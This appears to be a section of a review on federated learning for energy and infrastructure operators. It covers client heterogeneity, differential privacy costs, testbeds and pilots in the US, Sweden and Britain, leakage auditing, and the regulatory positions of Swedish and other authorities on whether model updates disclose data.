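Utilities own different equipment and run it differently, and households follow different schedules. *Heterogeneity-aware personalised federated learning for household energy forecasting* warns that clients that are larger or easier to predict can dominate a single averaged model and leave it forecasting poorly for difficult clients.

Ghosh and Mittal (2026), in *Federated learning for critical electrical infrastructure*, studied predictive maintenance for circuit breakers, large power transformers and emergency generators in substations. They measured their models' performance with the F-score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. When the clients' data followed different patterns, the score ranged from 0.60 to 0.88, depending on the number of clients, the training algorithm and how the data differed.

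The range shows how much these choices matter, but not how much the differences between clients reduce accuracy. Measuring that reduction would require the same models' scores on evenly mixed data. Thwe and colleagues made that comparison for intrusion detection and found that recall was much lower when the data were not evenly mixed.

Ghosh and Mittal got their best score, 0.88, with FedBN, a variant of FedAvg in which each client keeps its own normalisation layers and shares the rest of the model. Keeping those layers local may also help confidentiality, because the averages they store can reveal a client's typical readings. The server would still receive all the other weights, so this removes only one of several sources of leakage.

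Another algorithm in their comparison, FedProx, penalises a client's model for moving too far from the shared model. Bekdache and Shanbhag (2025) found in *DART* that FedProx took 6% more time, 7% more energy and 30% more memory than FedAvg on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor. The extra memory is probably for a copy of the shared model, which the client needs to measure the distance. Most gateways would have room for it. The Arduino model's weights take up 22 KB of the board's 32 KB of working memory, so a second copy would not fit.

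Other remedies require more computation from each client. Rahman and colleagues have every meter test several learning rates on a small sample of its data and then train with the best one. This fits the model to the household, but the tests add computing time to every round.

Grouping similar clients can itself reveal information. In *Optimizing Federated Learning for Scalable Power-demand Forecasting in Microgrids*, clients upload their average consumption for each of 273 days, and the server uses these averages to sort them into four groups with separate models. The experiment used commercial buildings, but the same list for a household would show when the residents were away on holiday. Compared with a single shared model, grouping raised average accuracy only from 88.6% to 88.9%, and one group did slightly worse. Each group also had 25 training clients instead of 100, so a secure sum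 would hide each client less well.

Noise reduces accuracy further, and how much depends heavily on the model and the task. Trieu and colleagues trained the three classifiers with differential privacy and raised the noise multiplier from 0.1 to 0.7.

| Data | AlexNet | LeNet-5 and SqueezeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats | 3–4% | 1–2% |
| Household electrical devices | 21–22% | Up to 3% |
| Faults in a vehicle subsystem | 35% | 13–18% |

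On the vehicle data, which has only two classes, AlexNet was about 92% accurate without noise, so the reported 35% loss in accuracy would leave it not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. The smaller models lost much less accuracy, which helps operators whose devices could not run AlexNet. All the data was on one server, so the losses do not include any effect of differences between clients.

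The two problems probably make each other worse. Differential privacy clips long updates before adding noise, and a plant that differs from the rest will often send a longer update because the shared model fits it badly. If the clipping norm is 1 and the plant's update has a length of 4, clipping shrinks the update to a quarter of its length. The added noise is the same size for every plant, so it obscures more of this plant's correction once clipping has shrunk it.

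In the closest measurement, an image experiment by Guo, Huang and colleagues, a standard differentially private method more than halved the accuracy of a model trained by dissimilar clients. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent experiment for substations or meters. It would need to report accuracy for each site, because a good average could easily hide a model's failure at one unusual plant.

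## Testbeds and pilots with infrastructure operators

Federated learning for infrastructure has moved from simulations on one computer to projects that involve network companies, but few of these projects report trying to measure what the model updates leak. *Experiences Building Enterprise-Level Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning to Power AI for Science* (Li, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual stages of such a project. Practitioners define the problem, simulate the federation on one machine or cluster, run a trial with real clients on small datasets that are often synthetic or public, and finally train on the clients' private data. The checks listed for the trial cover secure connections, data loading and scheduling, so a federation could pass them all even if it leaked every training record.

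### Simulations and laboratory equipment

Thwe and colleagues have so far tested their intrusion detector for power grids only in simulation. Its training data included traffic in four industrial protocols and samples of Industroyer, malware written to attack power grids. Only some of the simulated substations took part in each training round, to imitate absences caused by maintenance, delays or limited bandwidth.

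A simulation can skip steps that separate companies would find difficult. Thwe and colleagues rescaled each packet feature by its smallest and largest values before dividing the data among the substations. Real operators would have to agree on those values first, and an extreme value can be revealing. Each substation then compressed its features with principal component analysis, which replaces many related features with a few combined ones. If every substation computed its own compression, the same input to the shared model could represent different combinations of features at different sites. A common compression would solve this, but the operators would have to exchange statistics about their traffic to compute it.

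Asia Research News' *Training the grid to spot cyberattacks without seeing your data* describes a testbed at the Singapore University of Technology and Design that used Raspberry Pi computers in place of smart meters. The computers learned to recognise denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with fake traffic. The best model was about 97.9% accurate, and a second version with simulated meters in Amazon's cloud performed about as well. Communication took up a growing share of the time as the team went from 4 to 64 simulated meters. The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept and say that adoption would require pilots with real grid data.

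The table compares these two testbeds with the one that Imperatrice and Romano are building.

| Testbed | Clients | Data | Connections | Protection of updates | Leakage test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thwe and colleagues | 27 simulated substations | 7.7 GB of simulated and public packet recordings | All on one workstation | Secure link to the server assumed | None |
| Asia Research News | Raspberry Pis, and simulated meters in the cloud | Public recordings of attack traffic | Pis to a nearby computer; cloud messaging | None mentioned | None mentioned |
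| Imperatrice and Romano | Software containers standing in for energy equipment | Public household and wind-farm measurements | Emulated network with industrial protocols | Encrypted in transit, readable at the server | Planned |

The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory came closer to grid conditions in a trial described in *A Real-Time Implementation and Validation of Federated Learning for Grid Services* (2025). The laboratory's research platform connects real-time simulators to physical equipment, a method known as hardware in the loop. A simulator calculates the grid's voltages and currents as fast as they would change in reality and passes them to the equipment, whose responses feed back into the simulation. Researchers can then see what happens when a device reacts too late, without risking anyone's electricity supply.

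The trial examined how customers' devices could take part in retail electricity markets, help control voltage and help reconfigure the grid to keep it running. The abstract mentions computational challenges in deploying complex forms of federated learning, but no attack on the model updates. Confidentiality probably matters most in the market application, because a competitor who knew how a battery's owner responds to prices could bid against that owner.

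Using real-time equipment does not necessarily test federated training. In *Resilient Control of Networked Microgrids using Vertical Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Mukherjee, Hossain and colleagues (2025) trained controllers for three connected microgrids (small local power networks) in an ordinary simulation, then transferred them to a real-time testbed. The controllers worked convincingly there, but the testbed tested only the finished controllers, not the exchange of updates during training.

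Karisan, Rittipuakdee and colleagues (2026) put a federated system into everyday use at a Thai university and reported that peak load fell by 6.3% on average (*Real-Time Federated Learning for Smart Energy Management in an Educational Building*). However, a university is not an infrastructure operator, and if one organisation owns all the data, a leak between clients matters much less than it would between companies.

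### An auditor at the aggregation server

Imperatrice and Romano designed their testbed to measure leakage. They begin by noting that the Purdue model, which OT security teams use in their diagrams, shows sensor readings, commands and supervisory traffic but has no place for model updates.

Their remedy is the ML Plane, an additional view across the Purdue levels that shows how training data become model updates, where the updates travel and where the server combines them. On an ordinary network diagram, a security team would see an encrypted connection between an inverter and the aggregation server. In the ML Plane, the team would also see that the message was computed from the inverter's process readings and that the server can read it before averaging. The ML Plane is useful as an inventory if someone keeps it up to date, but it doesn't block or encrypt anything.

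Each piece of equipment in the testbed runs in its own software container, and NVIDIA FLARE, an open-source federated learning package, coordinates the training. A program called the Privacy Auditor runs beside the aggregation server and copies the clients' individual updates from memory before the server averages them. It then applies FedMIA, the membership inference attack for honest-but-curious servers, and compares the attack's predictions with the real training data. In October 2026, Imperatrice and Romano were still integrating the auditor and had no attack results.

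The current clients train regression models, which predict a number from energy measurements, so the first results will not directly concern intrusion detection, the project's subject. The testbed also groups clients with similar data into separate federations. This is a sensible way to represent different operating contexts, but it may make FedMIA look weaker, because the attack works best when clients differ.

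The same auditor would be hard to run in a live federation. Scoring its guesses requires knowing which records each client trained on, and operators joined the federation to avoid handing those over. The auditor also keeps copies of readable updates, so an intruder would have one more place to steal them from. With secure aggregation on, the auditor would receive only the sum of the clients' updates.

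Imperatrice and Romano regard secure aggregation as too resource-intensive for many OT devices and leave it for later work. At least on a Raspberry Pi, pairwise masking is light enough that overhead alone is a weak objection. Intermittent links are a better reason for caution. The testbed emulates them, so it could be used to measure how often clients would drop out of a round.

### Argonne's software on supercomputers and in the power sector

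Argonne National Laboratory in the United States develops APPFL, an open-source package for federated learning that supports differential privacy, homomorphic encryption and secure computation. Its largest published runs took place on supercomputers and used no grid data. *Scalable Cross-Facility Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Multiple Supercomputers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning a language model with seven billion weights on chemistry questions. Four machines at three US laboratories each trained on different kinds of questions. Over eight rounds, the shared model's test error fell from 1.39 to 0.37 and stayed below that of every machine's own model.

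The researchers reserved 64 nodes on each supercomputer so that all four could train together. The fastest machine processed more than eight times as many samples per second as the slowest, so they also adjusted the amount of local training so that each would finish in about 40 minutes. Without reservations, jobs had to wait in each machine's queue. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reports that these waits were unpredictable and could take up most of the total time. A utility's servers would not have such queues, but maintenance windows and approvals to connect could cause similar delays.

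Kotevska and colleagues also describe a federation that has gone beyond trials. Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos, the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, first trained language models together on public scientific papers. They then moved the system to larger classified machines and trained on proprietary data from all three sites. The laboratories share only model weights, but Kotevska and colleagues acknowledge that this still carries some risk, which other controls and release reviews have to manage.

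This is good evidence that institutions with very sensitive data can run federated training in production. However, the three laboratories serve the same government agency. A group of private utilities would have no common authority to decide who runs the server or who pays when something goes wrong.

Argonne's work for the power sector is at an earlier stage. In *Keeping Data Private While Learning Together*, Kim (2025) presented a load-forecasting study with data from 42 buildings in California, Illinois and New York. Models with some layers personalised for each building had the lowest error. Kim reports that privacy techniques worked with this system, but gives no results from an attack. Kim lists interoperability with grid operators among the remaining challenges and ends by asking what would make utilities more willing to adopt the method.

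Later plans are ambitious. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning for Foundation Models* describes a project to forecast energy use with national building data sets and to model grid operations as graphs, or networks of connected points. The U.S. Department of Energy's *GridFM* (2025) names IBM, the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec and NRECA, an association of US electric cooperatives, as collaborators on large grid models, and calls federated learning a promising way to train such models across institutions. A utility that used APPFL to train on its own operating data would go further than any of this work.

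APPFL's developers also designed it mainly for supercomputers, institutional clusters and commercial clouds (*Federated Learning on the American Science Cloud using APPFL*, 2026), which differ from a plant's control network. Kim says the team has tested it on small devices at Argonne. A utility could probably run it on a server next to the historian, but would have to work out its own way to get updates through the DMZ.

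### Swedish network companies

Sweden offers unusually good conditions for a federation of operators. It has about 170 local grid companies, which do not compete because each serves its own area, as Filip Kjellgren of AI Sweden, the national AI centre, points out in *Six AI initiatives for a smarter and more resilient power grid* (2025). Many smaller companies have too little data to forecast changes in customer demand, and regulations often prevent them from sharing what they have.

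AI Sweden's *Future electricity grids created with federated machine learning* describes a project that ran from October 2024 to October 2025. The partners hoped to produce a standard data structure, a proposal for a shared platform, a prototype model that recognises types of customers, and load profiles showing how consumption varies over time for a limited number of those types. The description gives no accuracy figures and does not specify client hardware or a defence.

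Vinnova funded the project with a grant of 328,240 kronor (about 30,000 US dollars), according to its record *The power grid of the future created with federated machine learning* (2024). That is enough for a feasibility study but not for much security testing. One work package covered data selection, connections to the companies' internal systems and cybersecurity, and the other covered training. The partners wanted to ensure that no data would leak between the companies, but neither work package's description includes an attack to test this.

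Such an attack would be worthwhile because attackers have reconstructed household load curves from updates more accurately than any other data. The software came from Scaleout, whose employees co-wrote the study by Valadi and colleagues. That study's results on images are little evidence that the grid companies' load curves are safe.

A second project, funded by the national transmission operator, Svenska kraftnät, ran from April 2025 to March 2026. According to AI Sweden's *Federated machine learning for creating power load profiles*, the main challenge was how companies could build a shared model without breaking the law. The partners also planned to test whether machine learning worked better than classical methods.

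That comparison matters for confidentiality, because a simple load profile may not need federated training. Suppose three companies serve 40, 9 and 1 bakeries, which together use 400, 99 and 11 kW at five in the morning. The companies could add up their loads and customer numbers under pairwise masks and get 510 kW for 50 bakeries, or 10.2 kW each, and nobody else would learn that the third company's only bakery used 11 kW. A profile that responds to weather or electricity prices would need a proper model, but the companies could decide case by case whether the improvement justifies the additional exposure.

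A national federation would also make differential privacy more practical. With ten clients and a model of 10,000 weights, the noise was about ten times as long as the longest permitted average update, even when a trusted party added it. With all 170 companies, it would be about 0.6 times as long. This is still a lot of noise for one round, and stronger protection would need more, but training might be feasible.

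Austria has a related project, FLEDGED, which aims to apply federated learning to solar inverters, heat pumps and customer data in low-voltage grids. The funding agency FFG lists increased security "by avoiding data transmission" among the project's objectives. Federated learning still transmits model updates, so the security gain depends on what those updates reveal.

The operators in these projects all run electricity networks, and conditions in water, rail or telecoms may differ. Telecoms companies usually compete for the same customers, so they would have a stronger reason to analyse one another's updates. Kotevska and colleagues report mature federated systems in finance and manufacturing, but none of the five efforts from which they draw lessons involved a utility.

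### When operators pool their data instead

British network operators are taking a different approach by building one AI model to detect defects in pylons, cables, insulators and fittings from photographs. National Grid leads the project, Foundational Shared Model Operations (FoSMo), which includes all three of Great Britain's transmission operators and two distribution operators. The project won £355,985 for its second phase from an innovation fund run by the energy regulator, Ofgem.

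The operators contribute anonymised data, and a company called Keen AI develops, maintains and hosts the models in the UK. National Grid says that data will be "retained and controlled within each asset operator's own environment" where the project requires it, which is hard to reconcile with its description of pooling. The originals may stay with each operator while Keen AI receives anonymised copies, or the promise may apply only to the data each operator uses to adapt the finished model. The announcement does not mention federated learning or specify who can see an operator's images and for how long. A prospective member should settle these access terms in the contract.

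Pooling the images has clear practical advantages. Defects are rare, so one operator may not have enough examples to train a reliable model. A specialist can also inspect pooled images, correct inconsistent labels and remove duplicates, which is much harder when the images stay with five companies. Keen AI has already processed more than a billion images for British network operators, so the project may not require them to trust a new company. National Grid expects savings of about £22.6 million over five years if all participating operators adopt the model, partly because they would no longer each build their own. A federated model could also avoid this duplicated work, but every operator would need training software.

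The main risk is that anonymisation may fail. A photograph stripped of names and coordinates can still show a number plate on a pylon or a recognisable hill behind it. If the locations could be recovered, a collection of images of damaged components could help a saboteur choose targets. Copies are also difficult to recall once they have left an operator, and a single break-in could expose all of them.

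Experiments on gradient inversion suggest that federated learning would probably hide full-size pylon images fairly well even without further defences, whereas load curves are much easier to reconstruct. Yet operators generally pool the images and use federated learning for load curves, because the law prevents them from pooling those. Legal restrictions thus push operators towards federated learning where it most needs secure aggregation or noise.

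Pooling is the simpler choice when the data describe common equipment rather than people or current operations, the owners do not compete, and they already trust someone to hold the data. It works less well for control traffic, which an operator can hardly anonymise without removing the addresses and commands that the detector has to learn. Household data fall in between. The Swedish research institute RISE analysed three years of anonymised data from 50,000 homes for Gothenburg's grid company, but anyone with a matching record may still be able to identify a household from its detailed load curve.

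Some utilities may not need to pool their data or use federated learning. Enlit World's *Grid foundational models emerging* describes an open-source project, led by IBM and including Hydro-Québec, to build general grid models that each utility can fine-tune on its own data. If a utility keeps its adapted model to itself, nobody else receives an update to analyse. But it doesn't benefit from other utilities' experience, such as an attack that only one of them has seen. Fraunhofer Center Digital Energy's *The AI.grids Initiative* describes a European programme that plans to generate synthetic data where operators cannot share real data. This could help with common situations, but a generator can reproduce records it was trained on, so its output needs testing too.

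### What a pilot can test

Pilots are most informative about problems between organisations. Kotevska and colleagues find that lack of coordination is the most common reason federations fail, and that contracts and approvals often set the schedule in regulated fields. Even when organisations share a data format, their data may not be comparable. One grid company might record a household's consumption after subtracting its solar production, while another records the two separately. Both could label their consumption column "load", and the shared model would then learn from a mixture of net and total consumption.

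Each operator also has to decide whether to let third-party software process its most sensitive data. Kotevska and colleagues recommend that publishers and independent reviewers sign each application, and that each site choose which reviewers to trust. A small utility could then rely on a review by a larger one. A pilot would show whether anyone is willing to review applications, and how long approval takes when the software changes.

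Data can leak during a pilot without anyone noticing. If the server's operator copied and analysed every update, the training would run exactly as before and the logs would contain nothing unusual. A pilot can therefore run for a year without an incident and provide no evidence that the updates are safe. Kotevska and colleagues list leakage auditing among the open problems for the field.

Operators could test for leakage without revealing their real records. Each could prepare 100 artificial load curves and toss a coin to decide whether to add each curve to its training data. An auditor would receive all 100 curves and use the model updates to guess which ones the operator had added. Random guessing would give about 50 correct answers and very rarely 70, so a score that high would suggest leakage. If the federation uses secure aggregation, the auditor should attack the summed updates and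 the finished model, since those are what a server would have.

The artificial curves would have to resemble real ones, because unusual records are easier to detect. A score near 50 would be reassuring only about the attack the auditor tried, so operators would need to repeat the test as attacks improve.

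## Regulatory reviews, official guidance and literature surveys

Regulators sometimes have to judge whether federated training discloses personal data before anyone has attacked the system. Sweden's privacy authority, Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten (IMY), did this for two healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital. With support from AI Sweden, the providers wanted to train a shared model to predict which heart-failure patients would be readmitted within 30 days.

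### The Swedish hospital case

The project was IMY's first regulatory sandbox, in which the authority works through legal questions with a project that has not yet begun to process personal data. IMY therefore gave advice rather than imposing a ban, and explained its reasoning in *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023). The providers had set up the training without real patient data, and IMY reports no attack results. It based its assessment on how known attacks work and on the providers' own account of the risks.

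IMY first considered whether each provider could train a model on its own patients' records and thought it probably could. Swedish law lets care providers process patient data to improve the quality of care. The legislators of the 1990s did not have AI in mind, but IMY and the National Board of Health and Welfare both favoured an interpretation that changes with technology.

It was harder to determine whether exchanging weights would disclose one provider's patient data to the other. Each provider would train the model for an agreed number of passes, send its weights to a central server and receive the combined weights. IMY considered attacks in which one provider used the trained shared model and its own patient records to learn about the other's patients.

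In the first attack, membership inference, the attacker feeds records of its own patients and some invented ones into the shared model. It uses the results to train a second model to recognise which patients were in the training data, then tests similar patient profiles on that second model. If the second model flags a profile that matches none of the attacker's own patients, the record probably came from the other provider. This works only if the two groups of patients overlap in characteristics such as age and length of stay. The providers estimated that an attack would take specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks' work, and might still fail.

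The second attack, model inversion, starts from a random patient profile and changes its values until the predicted probability of readmission is close to 1. IMY treats the resulting profile as a likely training record, but this inference is weak. If the model has learned that elderly patients with long stays often return, it will give a high score to any such profile, whether or not it describes a real patient, and it could give a low score to a real patient who never returned.

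IMY could not rule out that the providers would gain access to each other's patient data, which its *English Summary* calls "possible, albeit cumbersome". IMY treated this possible access as a disclosure, which needs its own legal basis. Patient data are generally secret under Swedish law, and IMY did not examine whether an exception applied. The providers therefore had a plausible legal basis for training locally but no established one for exchanging the weights.

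The size of the federation supports IMY's conclusion more strongly than either attack does. With only two providers, one that knows how the server weights the average can subtract its own contribution in every round, which gives it the same information as the server. The records were also short rows of values such as sex, age and length of stay, which are generally easier to reconstruct than photographs. Training for several passes over many patients' records would make reconstruction harder, but IMY's caution still seems justified.

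IMY stressed that its conclusion did not apply to every form of federated learning. It suggested simpler models, less training, better security and differential privacy as possible improvements, but did not test them. *Can the use of privacy-enhancing technologies enable federated learning for health data* reports follow-up experiments by Brännvall, Linge and Östman, who applied differential privacy and fully homomorphic encryption to standard textbook models. Encryption alone would not have resolved IMY's concern, because both providers need the decrypted model and the attacks use that model. Differential privacy would limit what the decrypted model reveals. Two providers may be enough for this, because the noise would have to hide one patient among many rather than a whole provider.

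### How likely an attack has to be

Valadi and colleagues say the project got no extension because of IMY's review. They object that the quality of such decisions depends on the available estimates of when attacks are feasible, and that excessive fear and false reassurance both do harm. This is a fair point, but their experiments cannot settle the Swedish case. They describe IMY's concern as gradient inversion, whereas IMY named membership inference and model inversion. They also tested image models, while the hospital project used tables of patient data.

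AI Sweden supported the hospital project and employs one of the study's authors. It also runs LeakPro, which it says followed the sandbox. LeakPro's public code includes the attacks from the study, so later projects can run attacks themselves before they ask a regulator for a judgement.

The legal threshold matters as much as the technical estimate. "Cannot rule out" is a very demanding standard because no experiment can exclude every future attack. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the question is instead whether anyone could identify a person by means they are reasonably likely to use. *En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning* (2026), from the Swedish government inquiry Utredningen om integritetsfrämjande teknik i förvaltningen, describes one way to check this, called the motivated-intruder test. A reasonably competent person without specialist knowledge tries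 to identify individuals from public sources, and the anonymisation counts as sufficient if the attempt fails.

The hospital model might well have passed that test, since the providers thought an attack would need a specialist. But the test poorly suits a federation, where the most likely attackers are the other members. A hospital or utility that trains models has specialists on its staff, similar data of its own and every version of the shared model.

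The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy authorities, expects organisations that call an AI model anonymous to be able to show that it is. The inquiry found no general guidelines for testing whether a model resists re-identification. It warned that this uncertainty can lead organisations to distort their data more than necessary or not to share it. Even if operators tested their federation with artificial records, a regulator would have to decide what attack success rate was acceptable.

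Norway's privacy authority, Datatilsynet, reached a milder conclusion in a 2022 sandbox on detecting money laundering. The banks explored training a model at one bank after another and checking for data leakage after each turn. According to the inquiry, Datatilsynet thought the risk of reconstructing personal data was low but hard to assess because the technology was new. Both countries apply the GDPR, and the conclusions do not conflict because the projects differed. Still, an operator with sites in both countries should not assume that one authority's view will satisfy the other.

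IMY has since become more encouraging. In *Integritet och ny teknik 2020–2024* (2025), it recommended that the government fund research on privacy-enhancing technology and that authorities reduce regulatory uncertainty through clearer guidance. It listed as advantages of federated analysis that nobody has to share the data or collect them in one place. But it wrote that no privacy-enhancing technology gives complete protection, and it did not withdraw its 2023 finding.

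Valadi and colleagues see a shift in Sweden's regulatory attitude and cite the 2026 inquiry as evidence. One of the inquiry's experts was an IMY specialist, but the inquiry does not represent IMY. It repeats IMY's concern that models may retain personal data, and sees a need to combine federated learning with other protective techniques. The shift is therefore more in how strongly Swedish authorities promote the technology than in how they assess its risks.

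### What guidance asks operators to do

Official guidance mostly leaves operators to justify their own choices. *Implementation Challenges in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, by Joseph Near, David Darais and Mark Durkee, is a post in the joint UK-US series on the subject, published on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology website. It advises organisations to identify the most important risks in their own setting and to check that their threat model, the description of the attackers a system must withstand, covers every capability behind those risks. For example, a utility that fears an intruder might take over the aggregation server needs more than a proof that assumes an honest-but-curious server.

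Two researchers interviewed for the series, Xiaowei Huang and Yi Dong of the University of Liverpool, say there is still no formal model that can describe the different assumptions about attackers. This makes defences hard to compare. For example, two vendors could both promise protection against a malicious server, but one might assume that the server cannot send different models to different clients. A buyer would have to ask each vendor exactly what it assumes the server can do.

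Another interviewee, Michael Fenton of the data company Trūata, says that small flaws in the overall design can cause privacy breaches. In his experience, these flaws typically arise when designers add privacy protection to an existing system to save time and money. Starting again may be the best solution, but it can be prohibitively expensive. Infrastructure operators would find this advice hard to follow, because they keep control equipment for decades and will nearly always have to add federated learning to existing systems.

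The UK's DSIT also offers a *Cost-benefit awareness tool*, produced with the country's data-protection regulator, though it is not regulatory guidance. It gives no figures because costs and benefits depend heavily on the use case, so an operator would need its own measurements.

Guidance on differential privacy also leaves organisations to choose epsilon, the limit on privacy loss. The inquiry recommends weighing the sensitivity of the data against the purpose of the analysis. The Singapore government sets no value in its guide and asks organisations to document the reasons for their choice. The values chosen for official statistics can be high. Israel used an epsilon of 9.98 to publish data from its birth registry, and the US Census Bureau used 19.61 for the 2020 census.

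Under the formal bound, even a value of 9.98 could raise an observer's certainty that a person's record was in the data from 50% to more than 99.99%. The Israeli team considered this value strong enough against realistic attackers, which may be true, since the bound describes the worst case. But a utility that copied the number would be relying on that judgement rather than on the mathematical guarantee. OpenDP, a project at Harvard University, keeps a voluntary register of the values that organisations have chosen. The register is useful for comparison, but other organisations' acceptance of a value does not make it safe.

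IMY gives more specific advice on trusted execution environments in *Betrodda exekveringsmiljöer för uppkopplade fordon* (2026), which covers a plan by the vehicle maker Volvo to process video from its lorries on a mobile operator's computers. The authority particularly stressed that Volvo should keep control of the encryption keys and of the function that checks attestation, the processor's evidence of which program it is running. Partly for this reason, it saw grounds for not treating the mobile operator as responsible for the personal data, provided Volvo could show that the protection worked in practice.

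A group of utilities could follow the same principle by holding the keys and checking the attestation themselves instead of leaving both to the company that runs the aggregation server. IMY describes data in such an environment as very difficult to read even with physical access to the machine. That description is too optimistic for some current server processors, given the interposer attacks published in 2025, especially when the suspected attacker owns the machine.

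CISA and its partner agencies published the main recent guidance for control systems in December 2025. They warn that models may retain process measurements, so an operator who follows the guidance would have to consider who receives the trained model, even if the raw measurements never leave the plant.

### Duties to people and duties to protect the plant

For a single model, an operator may have to comply with both personal data laws, which protect the people the data describe, and security rules, which protect the infrastructure. The table gives an example of each from the EU and the United States.

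| What needs protection | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | GDPR, Article 32: security measures must match the risk to individuals | California Public Utilities Code, section 8381: a publicly owned electric utility may not share a customer's consumption data without consent, with some exceptions |
| Information about the infrastructure | NIS2 Directive, Article 21: covered organisations must manage risks to their networks and systems, including risks to the confidentiality of data | Reliability standard CIP-011: covered grid companies must identify and protect information that could help someone gain access to their control systems or threaten them |

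NIS2 is the EU's main cybersecurity law for essential services, and member states implement it through national legislation. CIP-011 comes from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, whose standards are mandatory for the high-voltage grid. None of the four provisions mentions model updates, so an operator has to work out whether an update counts as protected information.

Whether federated learning on smart meter data complies with California's privacy rule may depend on the model. The rule forbids a publicly owned utility from making consumption data accessible to third parties without consent or an applicable exception. If an outside company runs the aggregation server and can recover a household's readings from its model update with one division, it would be hard to argue that the utility had kept them inaccessible. The argument would be much easier if secure aggregation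 gave the company only the sum of updates from thousands of households.

A pumping station's pressure readings do not usually relate to an identifiable person, so the GDPR would not normally apply to them. They could still help a saboteur, so security rules are relevant to them. An intrusion detector may fall under both kinds of law, because its training traffic can contain employees' account names as well as the addresses of control equipment.

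A defence can meet a utility's duty to protect customer data but not its duty to protect operational data. If a utility uses differential privacy to hide each customer's records, the shared model may still reveal when the utility runs its backup plant. The noise needed to hide this is rarely practical in a small federation, so the utility might instead leave the backup plant's data out of the training set, which would make the model less useful.

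The inquiry also points out that protective techniques only safeguard sharing that other legislation already allows in principle, so using them does not make an exchange lawful. It calls for authorities to clarify when encrypted data count as disclosed. Until they do, a Swedish public body that sends homomorphically encrypted updates to an outside server cannot be sure how the law will classify the transfer.

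### Surveys of use and of research

Public bodies in Sweden seldom use federated learning. In autumn 2025, the inquiry sent a questionnaire to 38 national agencies, municipalities and regions that handle large amounts of data, and 23 replied. The table shows how many used some of the techniques.

| Technique | Users among the 23 respondents |
|---|---|
| Anonymisation | 20 |
| Trusted execution environments | 9 |
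| Federated learning | 2 |
| Differential privacy | 2 |
| Secure multi-party computation | 1 |
| Homomorphic encryption | 0 |

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another. Some defence and law-enforcement agencies declined to answer, citing secrecy, so actual use may be higher than reported. The respondents were also not a sample of infrastructure operators. Their main reasons for not using the techniques were technical complexity and lack of knowledge, and some thought they might not be allowed to use them because the legal position was unclear. These answers identify the obstacles organisations perceive but do not establish whether the two federated systems leak data.

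The inquiry also collected examples from other countries. One of the most relevant to infrastructure is HARPOCRATES, an EU-funded research project that ended in September 2025. Regional authorities trained local models to detect cyber threats and combined them into a shared one. Homomorphic encryption protected the model information they sent, and a trusted execution environment protected the computation. The system performed well, but encryption lengthened training, and every participant needed enough data of similar structure and quality. The inquiry usually found no information on whether organisations kept using such systems after a project ended, so successful pilots are weak evidence of long-term adoption.

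Research on attacks is also narrow. In their review of earlier work, Valadi and colleagues found that studies of gradient inversion on images dealt almost exclusively with classifiers, usually tested on the same two public image collections. They know of no earlier study of object detectors, which a substation camera would probably use. They conclude that gradient inversion is much more limited in realistic settings than early demonstrations suggested, and report that three reviews from 2025 agree. That agreement carries less weight for load curves and control traffic, because reviews can only cover published attacks.

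Capano and colleagues reviewed only systems that combine cryptography with differential privacy, and found that a minority of these protect everything one user contributes. Their count therefore cannot show how often developers use neither defence. It also does not describe protection for a whole organisation, since a utility's contribution may include data from thousands of users.
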